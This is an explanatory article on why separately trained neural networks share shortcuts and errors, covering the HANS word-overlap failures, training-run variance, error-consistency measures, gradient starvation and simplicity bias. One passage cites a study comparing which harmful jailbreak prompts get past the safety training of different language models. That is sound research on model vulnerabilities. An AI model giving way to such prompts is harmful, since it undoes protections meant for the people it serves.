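# Why the same artefacts appear in independently trained neural networks

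## What counts as a recurring artefact and how recurrence is measured

A neural network computes its answers from a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on a collection of examples. Networks that different people train, at different times and from different starting weights, often develop the same odd behaviour. They rely on the same misleading cue, fail on the same inputs or produce the same fictional name. Other oddities appear in one network and vanish when somebody repeats the training. Which oddities recur, and after what changes, is evidence about whether they come from the data, the network's design, a common ancestor or the test that revealed them.

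Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, offers a simple case. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies that the banker saw the actor, but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctors. A classifier that only checks whether every word of the second sentence occurs in the first will answer "follows" both times, which is wrong for the second pair. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four classifiers of quite different design for this error. They trained all four on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, and tested them on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs they built so that the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer half the time. The classifiers scored between 67% and 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs, but mostly below 10% on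 the HANS pairs where the rules mislead, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

An artefact, or quirk, is a regularity in a model's behaviour or internals that the task does not require. Examples include a model's reliance on word overlap and a chatbot's habit of giving every fictional scientist the same surname. Agreement between two classifiers that both give the right answer is not an artefact, because the task requires it.

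*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut more narrowly, as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The review arranges decision rules in nested sets. Of the rules that fit the training examples, only some also work on new examples from the same source (an i.i.d. test set). Fewer of those also work on examples that differ systematically (an out-of-distribution test), as the designers' intended solution should. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the out-of-distribution one. A rule that only memorises the training examples is not a shortcut, because it fails the i.i.d. test. A chatbot's tendency to reuse one surname is not a shortcut either, because it doesn't improve any score.

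The review illustrates the definition with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels would have worked just as well on the training pictures, since the moons were also smaller, so the network had no way to identify the intended rule from those pictures.

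A cue's predictivity is how often it goes with the right answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. In the toy example all three cues had the same predictivity, so something else must have led the network to use location. Availability depends partly on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, could not have taken the location shortcut. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In MNLI, by contrast, the overlap cue was good but imperfect. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, a predictivity of about 89% where the rule applies. Even the contradicting pairs were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a negation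 only in the first sentence, and a classifier could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

### What can differ between two models

A training run is one complete training of a model. Much of what varies between runs is deliberate randomness. The software draws the initial weights at random, shuffles the training examples, and may also distort the examples (augmentation) or switch off random parts of the network during training (dropout). A number called the random seed fixes these choices, chiefly the initial weights and the data order. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) follows Pham and colleagues in calling these sources of variation algorithmic, to distinguish them from implementation-level sources in the software libraries and hardware. Pham and colleagues found that algorithmic sources could change a model's accuracy by as much as 10.8%, even after they excluded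 the weaker models.

Researchers can vary these sources one at a time. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation, then held two fixed and changed the third, with 4,000 runs per setting. When training lasted 64 passes through the data, changing only the initial weights gave test accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.158%, while changing all three gave 0.160%. With 4 passes, the figures were 0.38% and 0.45%. One source alone produced nearly the whole spread, which is strange if each source contributes a share.

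This happens because training amplifies small disturbances. In an experiment from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, led to nearly as much variability as all the other sources combined. Hardware can introduce disturbances of that size, since a graphics processor may add up a long list of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that with all other randomness removed, repeated runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions, while on a graphics processor the weights diverged within 100 training steps. For one family of image classifiers, *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) gives a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.02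 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds, and attributes nearly 74% of the spread to the hardware. That percentage should be read with caution, because if almost any disturbance sets off most of the variation, the variation does not divide into separate shares for the hardware, the initial weights and the data order.

Two runs with the same seed can produce different networks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares which harmful prompts get past the safety training of separately pretrained language models. It also repeats a published run with the same seed to see how much hardware and software contribute to the differences. Most papers call an artefact "seed-specific" if it appears in some runs but not others. "Run-specific" is safer because it covers any difference between runs that share architecture and data,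 whether or not they share a seed.

Models can also differ in choices that people make on purpose. One is the architecture, meaning which computations the network performs and in what arrangement. Another is the training, which for language models has two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, and post-training then teaches that model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or match people's preferences. Two models can differ in the data or the method of either stage. Chang and colleagues use "data recipe" for a pretraining corpus together with its filtering, deduplication and mixing choices. The term is useful because two corpora from the same websites can differ a good deal after filtering. Two post-trained models may also come from the same base model, in which case they share a whole pretraining run and don't count as independent here.

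The word "systematic" is unclear unless the factor that the models share is named. If ten runs of one architecture on one corpus all show an artefact, it is systematic across runs for that architecture and corpus. It may still vanish with another architecture or corpus, so calling it systematic without saying more leaves open whether the data or the architecture is the suspected cause.

### What follows when an artefact survives a change

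In all these comparisons, an artefact that survives a change in one factor did not need that factor's particular value, and everything the models still share remains a candidate cause. Experimenters can infer more by varying two factors in combination. McCoy and colleagues did this by retraining their four classifiers on MNLI plus 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. Of the four, ESIM and DA ("decomposable attention") make a clean comparison. ESIM reads the words of a sentence in order, while DA treats the sentence as an unordered bag of words.

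| | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI plus HANS-like pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM (has word order) | Near-zero accuracy where the overlap rule misleads | Does very well |
| DA (lacks word order) | Near-zero accuracy where the overlap rule misleads | Does well except where the answer turns on word order |

In the MNLI column, the artefact appears in both architectures, so insensitivity to word order was not necessary for it. The two classifiers also share the MNLI data, the general training method and the HANS test, and the column alone cannot show which of these matters. In the ESIM row, only the data changed and the failure disappeared, so the shortage of counterexamples in MNLI was a necessary part of its cause. The failure that remains in DA after retraining comes from the architecture, since no amount of data could enable DA to distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from its reverse.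 The similar near-zero scores in the MNLI column therefore have partly different causes.

The retrained classifiers may have improved only by memorising the sentence patterns in the extra pairs. When the experimenters withheld some patterns from the retraining of BERT, the strongest of their four classifiers, it coped with some of the withheld patterns and failed completely on others. BERT is also less suitable for the table than ESIM, because it had already learned from a huge body of other text. Replacing ESIM with BERT would change both the architecture and the data, and McCoy and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the other text explains BERT's somewhat better scores.

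John Stuart Mill described the underlying difficulty in *A System of Logic* (1843). Many different causes can produce a given type of character, so two people may have the same character even if their previous lives were nothing alike. Mill's Method of Agreement, which looks for the one circumstance common to all the cases, goes wrong whenever an effect has several possible causes. His Method of Difference, which compares two cases alike in every circumstance but one, avoids this problem. Mill thought two cases were enough for this method, but neural networks require more because nobody can change an architecture or a dataset and leave the rest of the run as it was. Even a tiny change to one weight sends training down another path. A quirk present in one network and absent from another might be specific to the run, and the overlap rule itself is stronger in some reruns of BERT than in others.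 An experimenter therefore needs several runs of each combination of architecture and dataset, and has to compare the difference between combinations with the ordinary difference between reruns.

### Measuring agreement on errors

For classifiers, recurrence usually means failing on the same inputs. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs whatever their methods. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency instead, an adaptation of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. It takes each answer simply as right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, they will agree by chance on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Then

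error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An error consistency of 0 means the two classifiers agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means they always succeed and fail together, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different inputs. If two classifiers are each 90% accurate, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 0.91 of the inputs, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. In a test of 1,000 inputs, each makes 100 errors, and they share 55 of them, compared with about 10 for independent classifiers.

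*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency using a model in which the second classifier copies the first one's result on some fraction of the inputs and otherwise succeeds or fails independently, at the same accuracy. Error consistency then equals the fraction copied, which is one half in the example. This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ. A classifier with 90% accuracy and one with 60% would agree on 58% of inputs by chance and can agree on at most 70%, so their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the weaker one fails on every input that the stronger one gets wrong. If one of the two makes no errors, the value is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy.

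The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 test inputs. They also reanalysed two influential benchmarks that compare vision models with people. The gap between machines and humans remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. A slightly higher consistency for one pair of networks than for another therefore means little without a confidence interval.

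Error consistency also does not distinguish between different wrong answers, so two networks count as agreeing if one mistakes a cat for an elephant and the other mistakes the same cat for a bottle. And it measures only behaviour, which does not determine the method that produced it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, sorting algorithms that return identical lists by different steps. They treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies.

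### Correcting for sampling noise

Many artefacts appear only some of the time, and how often can depend on the prompt. A chatbot might use a certain invented name in 3 of 20 replies to one prompt and in 15 of 20 replies to another. To compare two chatbots, a researcher can calculate this rate for each chatbot on every prompt, then correlate the two lists of rates. But each rate is only an estimate. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 replies will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and these random errors lower the correlation. Even two sets of replies from the same model would have a correlation below 1.

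The remedy, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, is to divide the observed correlation r by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Reliability here is the expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same model. If the observed correlation is 0.72 and both reliabilities are 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8. Chang and colleagues collected 20 replies per prompt and estimated reliability by correlating each model's odd-numbered replies with its even-numbered ones. Half the replies give a noisier measurement than the full set, so they scaled the result up with a standard formula. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full set is 2h / (1 + h), so a correlation of 0.82 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.9.

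The correction matters most when some models give more erratic replies than others, because without it the erratic ones would look less alike than they are. It assumes that chance misses in one model are independent of those in the other, and it removes only those misses. If an automatic grader misreads the same kind of reply from both models, the error stays in the corrected figure as apparent similarity.

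### Hard inputs, wrong labels and the need for a null

Two networks can fail on the same photograph because both learned the same bad rule, because the photograph is dark and blurred, or because it was mislabelled. If it was mislabelled, both networks may have given the right answer and still be scored as sharing an error. Every comparison therefore needs a null, meaning the similarity that two models would show without the effect in question. The chance term in error consistency is a weak null because it assumes that errors are independent, as if every input were equally hard. A value above 0 shows only that this assumption is false. The proper null for chatbots is disputed.

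Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained variants of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed mostly one factor at a time, including the initial weights, the data order, the hardware randomness, the learning rate and the architecture. Error consistency with the original network stayed around 0.7 across these changes. The results for individual images suggest that this agreement reflects differences in image difficulty rather than a single strategy learned by all the networks. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the test images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. Had the images been equally hard and the networks independent, at their average accuracy of 69%, all 13 would have been right on fewer than 1% of images and all wrong on practically none.

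Meding and colleagues then removed the images on which the networks were unanimous and, without retraining the networks, found that error consistency fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. Part of that fall results from the procedure itself, because every pair of networks agreed on every image removed. They reply that any two networks could still agree on the remaining images, which is true but doesn't establish how much of the fall the procedure caused. It is safer to conclude that the figure of 0.7 depended heavily on the mix of very easy and very hard images. Wrong labels, which affect around 6% of ImageNet's test images, explained little of the agreement. Difficulty explained more, and people could also recognize it. Volunteers asked which of two images a network would find easier chose correctly 81% of the time.

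Human answers can also help check whether difficulty explains the errors in the word-overlap case. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of the HANS pairs to 95 crowd workers and three linguists. The linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers scored 76%, well below the 92% that another study had found for such workers on MNLI, so the HANS pairs are harder. Yet the workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), whereas the classifiers were nearly always right when it followed and nearly always wrong when it didn't. If difficulty were the only problem, the classifiers would have scored closer to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on both kinds of pair. BERT scored 0% on pairs that merely swap subject and object, although earlier tests had shown that it can tell subjects from objects. A score that far below chance requires a rule that favours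 the wrong answer.

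## Theories of why separate networks learn the same shortcut

McCoy and colleagues trained four classifiers with different designs and starting weights on MNLI, and all four learned the word-overlap rule. Other rules would have fitted the training pairs at least as well, so a theory of recurrence has to explain why networks with different starting points learn the same one.

Most of the theories begin with gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The starting weights are random, but the direction in which they first move can depend almost entirely on the data, as a classifier with two weights shows.

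### The first step of training

Suppose a classifier labels each input +1 or −1 using two cues. The core cue has size 1 and always has the same sign as the correct label. The shortcut cue has size 3 and has that sign on 90% of the training inputs. The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs the score's sign. Its loss on an input is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score multiplied by the correct label, so m is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise.

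When both weights are near zero, every score is near zero, and each input pulls on a cue's weight by half the cue's size. Averaged over the training inputs, the pull on the core weight is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The pull on the shortcut weight is 0.5 × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2, because the 10% of inputs with a misleading shortcut pull the other way. A step of rate h changes the core weight by 0.5h and the shortcut weight by 1.2h. The core cue then adds 0.5h to the score in favour of the right answer, while a correct shortcut cue, which is 3 units in size, adds 3 × 1.2h = 3.6h.

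Where the cues conflict, m changes by 0.5h − 3.6h = −3.1h, so the classifier gives the wrong answer unless the initial weights contribute more than 3.1h in the other direction. If their contribution is smaller than that, every random seed leads to the same errors after one step. More generally, a cue of predictivity p contributes 0.5h × size² × (2p − 1). Size is squared because a larger cue causes a larger change in its weight, and that weight is then multiplied by the cue's size. A shortcut with 90% predictivity would therefore outweigh the core cue at any size above about 1.12.

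In this model the advantage is temporary. With h = 0.1 and weights starting at zero, the classifier mislabels the conflicting inputs for roughly the first hundred steps and labels them correctly from then on. Inputs that it already classifies correctly affect the weights less and less, so the conflicting tenth comes to dominate the loss, and only the core cue can correct those inputs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier proofs that, if a linear boundary can separate the two classes, linear networks trained by gradient descent converge to the maximum-margin classifier. The boundary of that classifier lies as far as possible from the nearest training input.

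Here the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. For m to be at least 1 on both kinds of input, the weights must satisfy

core + 3 × shortcut ≥ 1 and core − 3 × shortcut ≥ 1,

and the smallest weights that do so are 1 for the core cue and 0 for the shortcut. Gradient descent approaches this solution only in proportion. The shortcut weight levels off at about 0.37 while the core weight keeps growing, so the shortcut's share of the score tends to zero. If real networks behaved like this one, a shared shortcut would only mean that everybody had stopped training too early.

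### Why deep networks can keep the shortcut

In a deep network, a cue affects the output through a product of weights in successive layers. Replacing each of the two weights above with the product of two equal factors imitates this. The pull on each factor is then proportional to the other factor, so each product grows at a rate proportional to its own size. While the scores are still near zero, the core product grows like e^t and the shortcut product like e^(2.4t), where t is the number of steps times h. A shortcut that starts at a tenth of the core's value catches up at t ≈ 1.6, when the core has grown only about fivefold. If the initial weights are small enough, the shortcut overtakes the core cue before either has much effect on the score, and the initial ratio hardly matters. Two cues of equal size and predictivity would grow equally fast, so their initial ratio would persist and the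 random seed would determine which one dominated.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) restates the general result for two-layer linear networks. When training starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the main patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and the time until it learns each one is inversely proportional to that pattern's strength.

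A linear network of any depth can correctly classify the tenth of examples in which the shortcut and the core cue conflict only by relying mainly on the core cue. A network with nonlinear units can also reduce its loss by keeping the shortcut and memorising the exceptions.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues seems to show this happening. They built inputs with 50 coordinates, one of which predicted the label with 95% accuracy through a single threshold. Each of the others predicted it perfectly, but only if a network divided the coordinate's range into seven alternating slabs. Fully connected networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data and about 94% to 95% on new inputs. When the experimenters scrambled the simple coordinate, accuracy fell to chance, and the networks were insensitive to all the others. Yet networks of the same design reached 100% accuracy with the same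 number of examples when the simple coordinate was removed. The original networks had evidently fitted most of the training inputs on which the simple coordinate did not help, without learning to use any of the perfectly predictive ones.

### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy loss is another reason the core cue may never catch up with the shortcut. Each input contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong answer, so inputs that the shortcut already handles well barely change the weights. This happens even in the two-cue model, where with h = 0.1 the magnitude of the gradient on the core weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 by about step 17, although the core cue is as informative as it was at the start.

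Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their analysis, the most frequent features of a class deprive rarer ones of gradient, so networks learn the rarer ones more slowly. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in networks wide enough to behave as linear functions of their weights, when the two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled.

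Their illustration uses two crescent-shaped classes of points. If no straight line separates the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. If the crescents are shifted slightly so that a straight line can pass through a narrow gap between them, the network separates the classes almost entirely by horizontal position. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser (Adam) or a different architecture.

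The network learned the curved boundary when Pezeshki and colleagues targeted the proposed mechanism. They replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, which in their equations removes the coupling between features. This result is better evidence for starvation than the straight boundary alone, which several other theories would also predict. Starvation may also intensify late in training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that a few prominent neurons can come to dominate a two-layer network, and proposes that training to a very small loss may strengthen the bias, the opposite of what happens in the two-cue model.

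### Simple functions and low frequencies

These mechanisms favour whichever cue gets ahead early in training, but we can't tell from them which cue that will be when the cues differ in kind as well as size. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that cue allows. A cue that a single threshold can separate needs one piece, and a cue whose classes alternate across k slabs needs k − 1.

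By this measure, the bias was extreme in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Networks given one simple cue and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the simple one. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it couldn't use the digit. Shah and colleagues also proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on a threshold cue come to exceed those on an equally predictive three-slab cue by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The proof covers random initial weights and holds with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, so when d is large, networks trained from different seeds should nearly always develop the same bias.

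Spectral bias is the tendency of a neural network to learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. Any function can be written as a sum of waves, and the low-frequency waves change more slowly as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. It learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time proportional to the square of the frequency for functions of one variable, so a wave of frequency 50 would take 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 5. A label that flips six times across seven slabs is a higher-frequency function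 than a label that flips once at a threshold, so spectral bias would lead a network to learn the threshold cue before the slabs.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) explains why random initial weights need not disturb this order. It proves that very wide networks learn along separate directions, each at its own speed. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another, determines both the directions and the speeds. The wider the network, the less this kernel depends on the random initial weights. Two wide networks with the same architecture and data therefore learn the same functions in nearly the same order. Practical networks are not infinitely wide, but *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) reports spectral bias in modern image classifiers too.

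Another theory, which does not depend on training order, is that separate runs learn the same shortcut because most of the weight settings they could reach implement much the same simple rule. When Rahaman and colleagues randomly disturbed the weights of a trained network, the high-frequency parts of its learned function deteriorated much more than the low-frequency ones. Complex functions seem to need finely tuned weights, and so occupy a small share of all possible weight settings. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes earlier work that estimated how often randomly chosen weights, among those that fit the training data perfectly, produce a given function. These estimates correlated well with how often ordinary training found that function.

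### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, argue that Pezeshki's notion of strength mixes how reliable a cue is (its predictivity) with how easily a network can extract it (its availability). They built datasets in which they could set the two separately. Each input was a list of 100 numbers that combined a core cue, right 90% of the time, with a shortcut cue of adjustable predictivity. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. They gave each network a shortcut bias score from −1 to 1, based on how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core cue, minus the same figure for the statistically optimal classifier.

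When two cues were equally predictive, eight-layer networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53 towards it. In a test where the shortcut was amplified 64 times relative to the core cue and was right 85% of the time, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. Networks with nonlinear units were also more biased towards it than linear ones trained on the same data.

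The result also holds for images. Hermann and colleagues drew a square and a larger circle whose colours predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too heavily on the circle even when the square was more predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When they kept the bird 99% predictive and made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting parts of the background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy again. Because the bird was equally predictive throughout, these interventions show that availability affects which cue a network uses.

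The accompanying theory treats very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations. It finds that linear networks have no bias towards the more available cue, while networks of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) do. This is compatible with the two-cue example, because the theorem describes the solution that training reaches and the example describes its first steps. A ReLU network is biased towards the more available cue whenever that cue also has the larger product of availability and μ, a quantity that increases with predictivity. For predictivities of 85% and 90%, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the bias favours the less predictive cue once it is more than about 1.24 times as available. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which may be why the experiments used much larger ratios.

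Hermann and colleagues found shortcut bias in networks trained with squared error. Pezeshki's theorem assumes cross-entropy, so the gradient starvation it describes cannot fully explain the bias.

### Which of two equally useful features a network keeps

Availability can explain which cue a network ends up using only if it can be measured without observing that outcome. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured it before training. They generated pictures that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and passed them through networks with random weights. They then trained a linear classifier to identify each feature from the activity in the upper layers. The classifiers were most accurate for colour, followed by shape and then texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50.

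They then trained networks on labels that two of the features each predicted perfectly. When the two features were colour and shape, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly, and when they were shape and texture, the networks represented shape more clearly. In each case, the feature represented more clearly was the one that had been easier to read before training. The other feature could become harder to read than it was in the untrained network, although it also predicted every label.

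Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half, while the hard feature in the second half required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. Five-layer networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. The easy feature had again been more decodable before training. The experiment used only five runs per condition and 256 training examples, so the exact point at which the networks switch between features may not hold for larger datasets.

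### The objection that simplicity is relative

The main objection to all these accounts is that a cue's simplicity depends on the network and the inputs it receives. The exclusive-or is hard to learn from the two digits alone, but trivial for a network that receives it as an extra input. Architecture also matters. In the toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, location was an easy cue for a fully connected network but unusable for a convolutional one. Even the order in which networks learn frequencies can change. Rahaman and colleagues found that high-frequency functions become easier to learn when the data lie on an intricately curved surface within the input space. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) examines how spectral bias also varies with the activation function.

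Simplicity bias is also hard to measure. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that without a general definition of a feature, researchers had to demonstrate the bias on partly artificial datasets whose features they could choose. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticises existing measures on similar grounds and proposes one based on frequency.

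One reply accepts that simplicity is relative and measures it for the learner in question. Decodability before training does this, and so does the theory of Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained,

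where N is the number of training examples. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits per label. If a perfect rule took 470 more bits to describe, the shortcut would be cheaper below about 1,000 examples and the perfect rule above that. The description length depends on the learner, because Marty and colleagues estimate it from how many examples a network needs to learn the rule when no other cue is available.

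Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a watermark. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on digit shape in one set of experiments, and from digit shape to the less robust watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This strongly supports a relative notion of simplicity when the cues are neatly separable. They acknowledge that real cues are often only partly predictive and may interact, and that networks switch gradually, whereas the theory predicts abrupt changes.

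Another reply is that the same cues tend to be easy to learn across common architectures. Shah and colleagues found the same extreme preference for the simplest cue in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. All three were vulnerable to essentially the same small disturbance of the input, which altered almost nothing except that cue. But a ranking of cues found on one set of images can't be assumed for another. Networks trained on Hermann and Lampinen's pictures favoured shape over texture, whereas those trained on ImageNet photographs tend to classify by texture.

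What counts as simple also depends on the optimiser. Shah and colleagues and Pezeshki and colleagues found that changing the optimiser made no difference, but neither group tested Muon, a newer method that some developers have adopted for large language models. With gradient descent, a network learns strong patterns first, whereas Muon rescales each update so that the network learns all patterns at the same speed. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits to which they had added one bright pixel, whose position gave away the answer. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent ended up relying mainly on the digit, while those trained with Muon on the same data relied mainly on the pixel. When the pixel was made brighter, the Muon networks became the better ones at recognising digits without it. Many networks may therefore learn the same shortcut partly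 because they were trained with the same optimiser.

The objection only slightly weakens the theories when one architecture is retrained on one dataset, because those runs share the same encoding, layers and optimiser, and so the same standard of simplicity. It matters much more when a shortcut recurs across architectures, where the theories predict agreement only if the same cues are easy for each architecture to learn.

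### What the theories predict for repeated training

All of these accounts predict that separate runs will agree on cues that are frequent and much easier to extract than the alternatives, because the difference in growth rates then outweighs any difference in the initial weights. Shah and colleagues' result with ensembles fits this prediction. Combining the answers of several independently trained networks did not help with the complex cues, because none of the networks used them.

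These theories also predict that networks will disagree where the training data leave several solutions equally good, a condition called underspecification. Small initial differences can then decide which cue a network uses. The theory of Marty and colleagues implies that reruns should also differ more in the cue they use when the amount of data is near the point where neither of two rules has an advantage than when it is well above or below that point. Their paper does not report a test of this.

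Hermann and Lampinen provide some direct evidence on agreement between runs. They compared which pictures two networks represented as similar to each other, using a correlation in which 1 means identical patterns. Two untrained networks had a similarity of 0.619. Pairs trained to recognise shape had a mean similarity of 0.624, which is too close to the untrained figure to show that training produced agreement. Pairs trained on the harder texture task had a mean of 0.408. In the binary-digit task, too, networks that could use a reliable easy feature were more alike than those that had to compute the exclusive-or. The results show more clearly that learning a hard feature made networks less alike than they were at the start, presumably because there are many different ways to compute it.

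## Experiments that change only the random seed

The most direct way to find out whether a shortcut recurs is to train the same network on the same data many times, changing only the random seed. The earliest such experiments used small artificial tasks. In 2018, Weber and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network to replace symbols in a sequence. Every copy scored above 99% on ordinary test items, but on one set of items unlike the training examples, scores ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. Researchers deliberately left certain examples out of the training sets for such tasks, so networks trained on natural text might have varied less. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, reviewed this work and then tested networks trained on natural text, using MNLI and HANS.

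### One hundred runs of BERT

Developers adapt the pretrained BERT to a task by fine-tuning it, which is a much shorter round of training. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

The runs behaved almost identically on ordinary MNLI pairs. Their accuracies lay between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs labelled 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs correctly, and all 100 mislabelled another 526. Some of those 526 pairs are probably labelled wrongly in the dataset, and others require counting or knowledge of the world. Others have nearly the same words in both sentences although the second doesn't follow from the first, and the word-overlap rule would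 lead every run to mislabel them.

The runs differed far more on HANS. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on cases where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. The range depended heavily on the kind of sentence, as these examples from HANS show. In each one, the second statement does not follow from the first.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Accuracy over 100 runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0–66% | 19% |
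| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4–76% | 41% |
| Clause after "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | 14–70% | 41% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0–4% | 1% |
| Clause after a verb | The managers heard the secretary resigned. / The managers heard the secretary. | 0–5% | 2% |
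| Reduced relative clause | The senators paid in the office danced. / The senators paid in the office. | 0–2% | under 1% |
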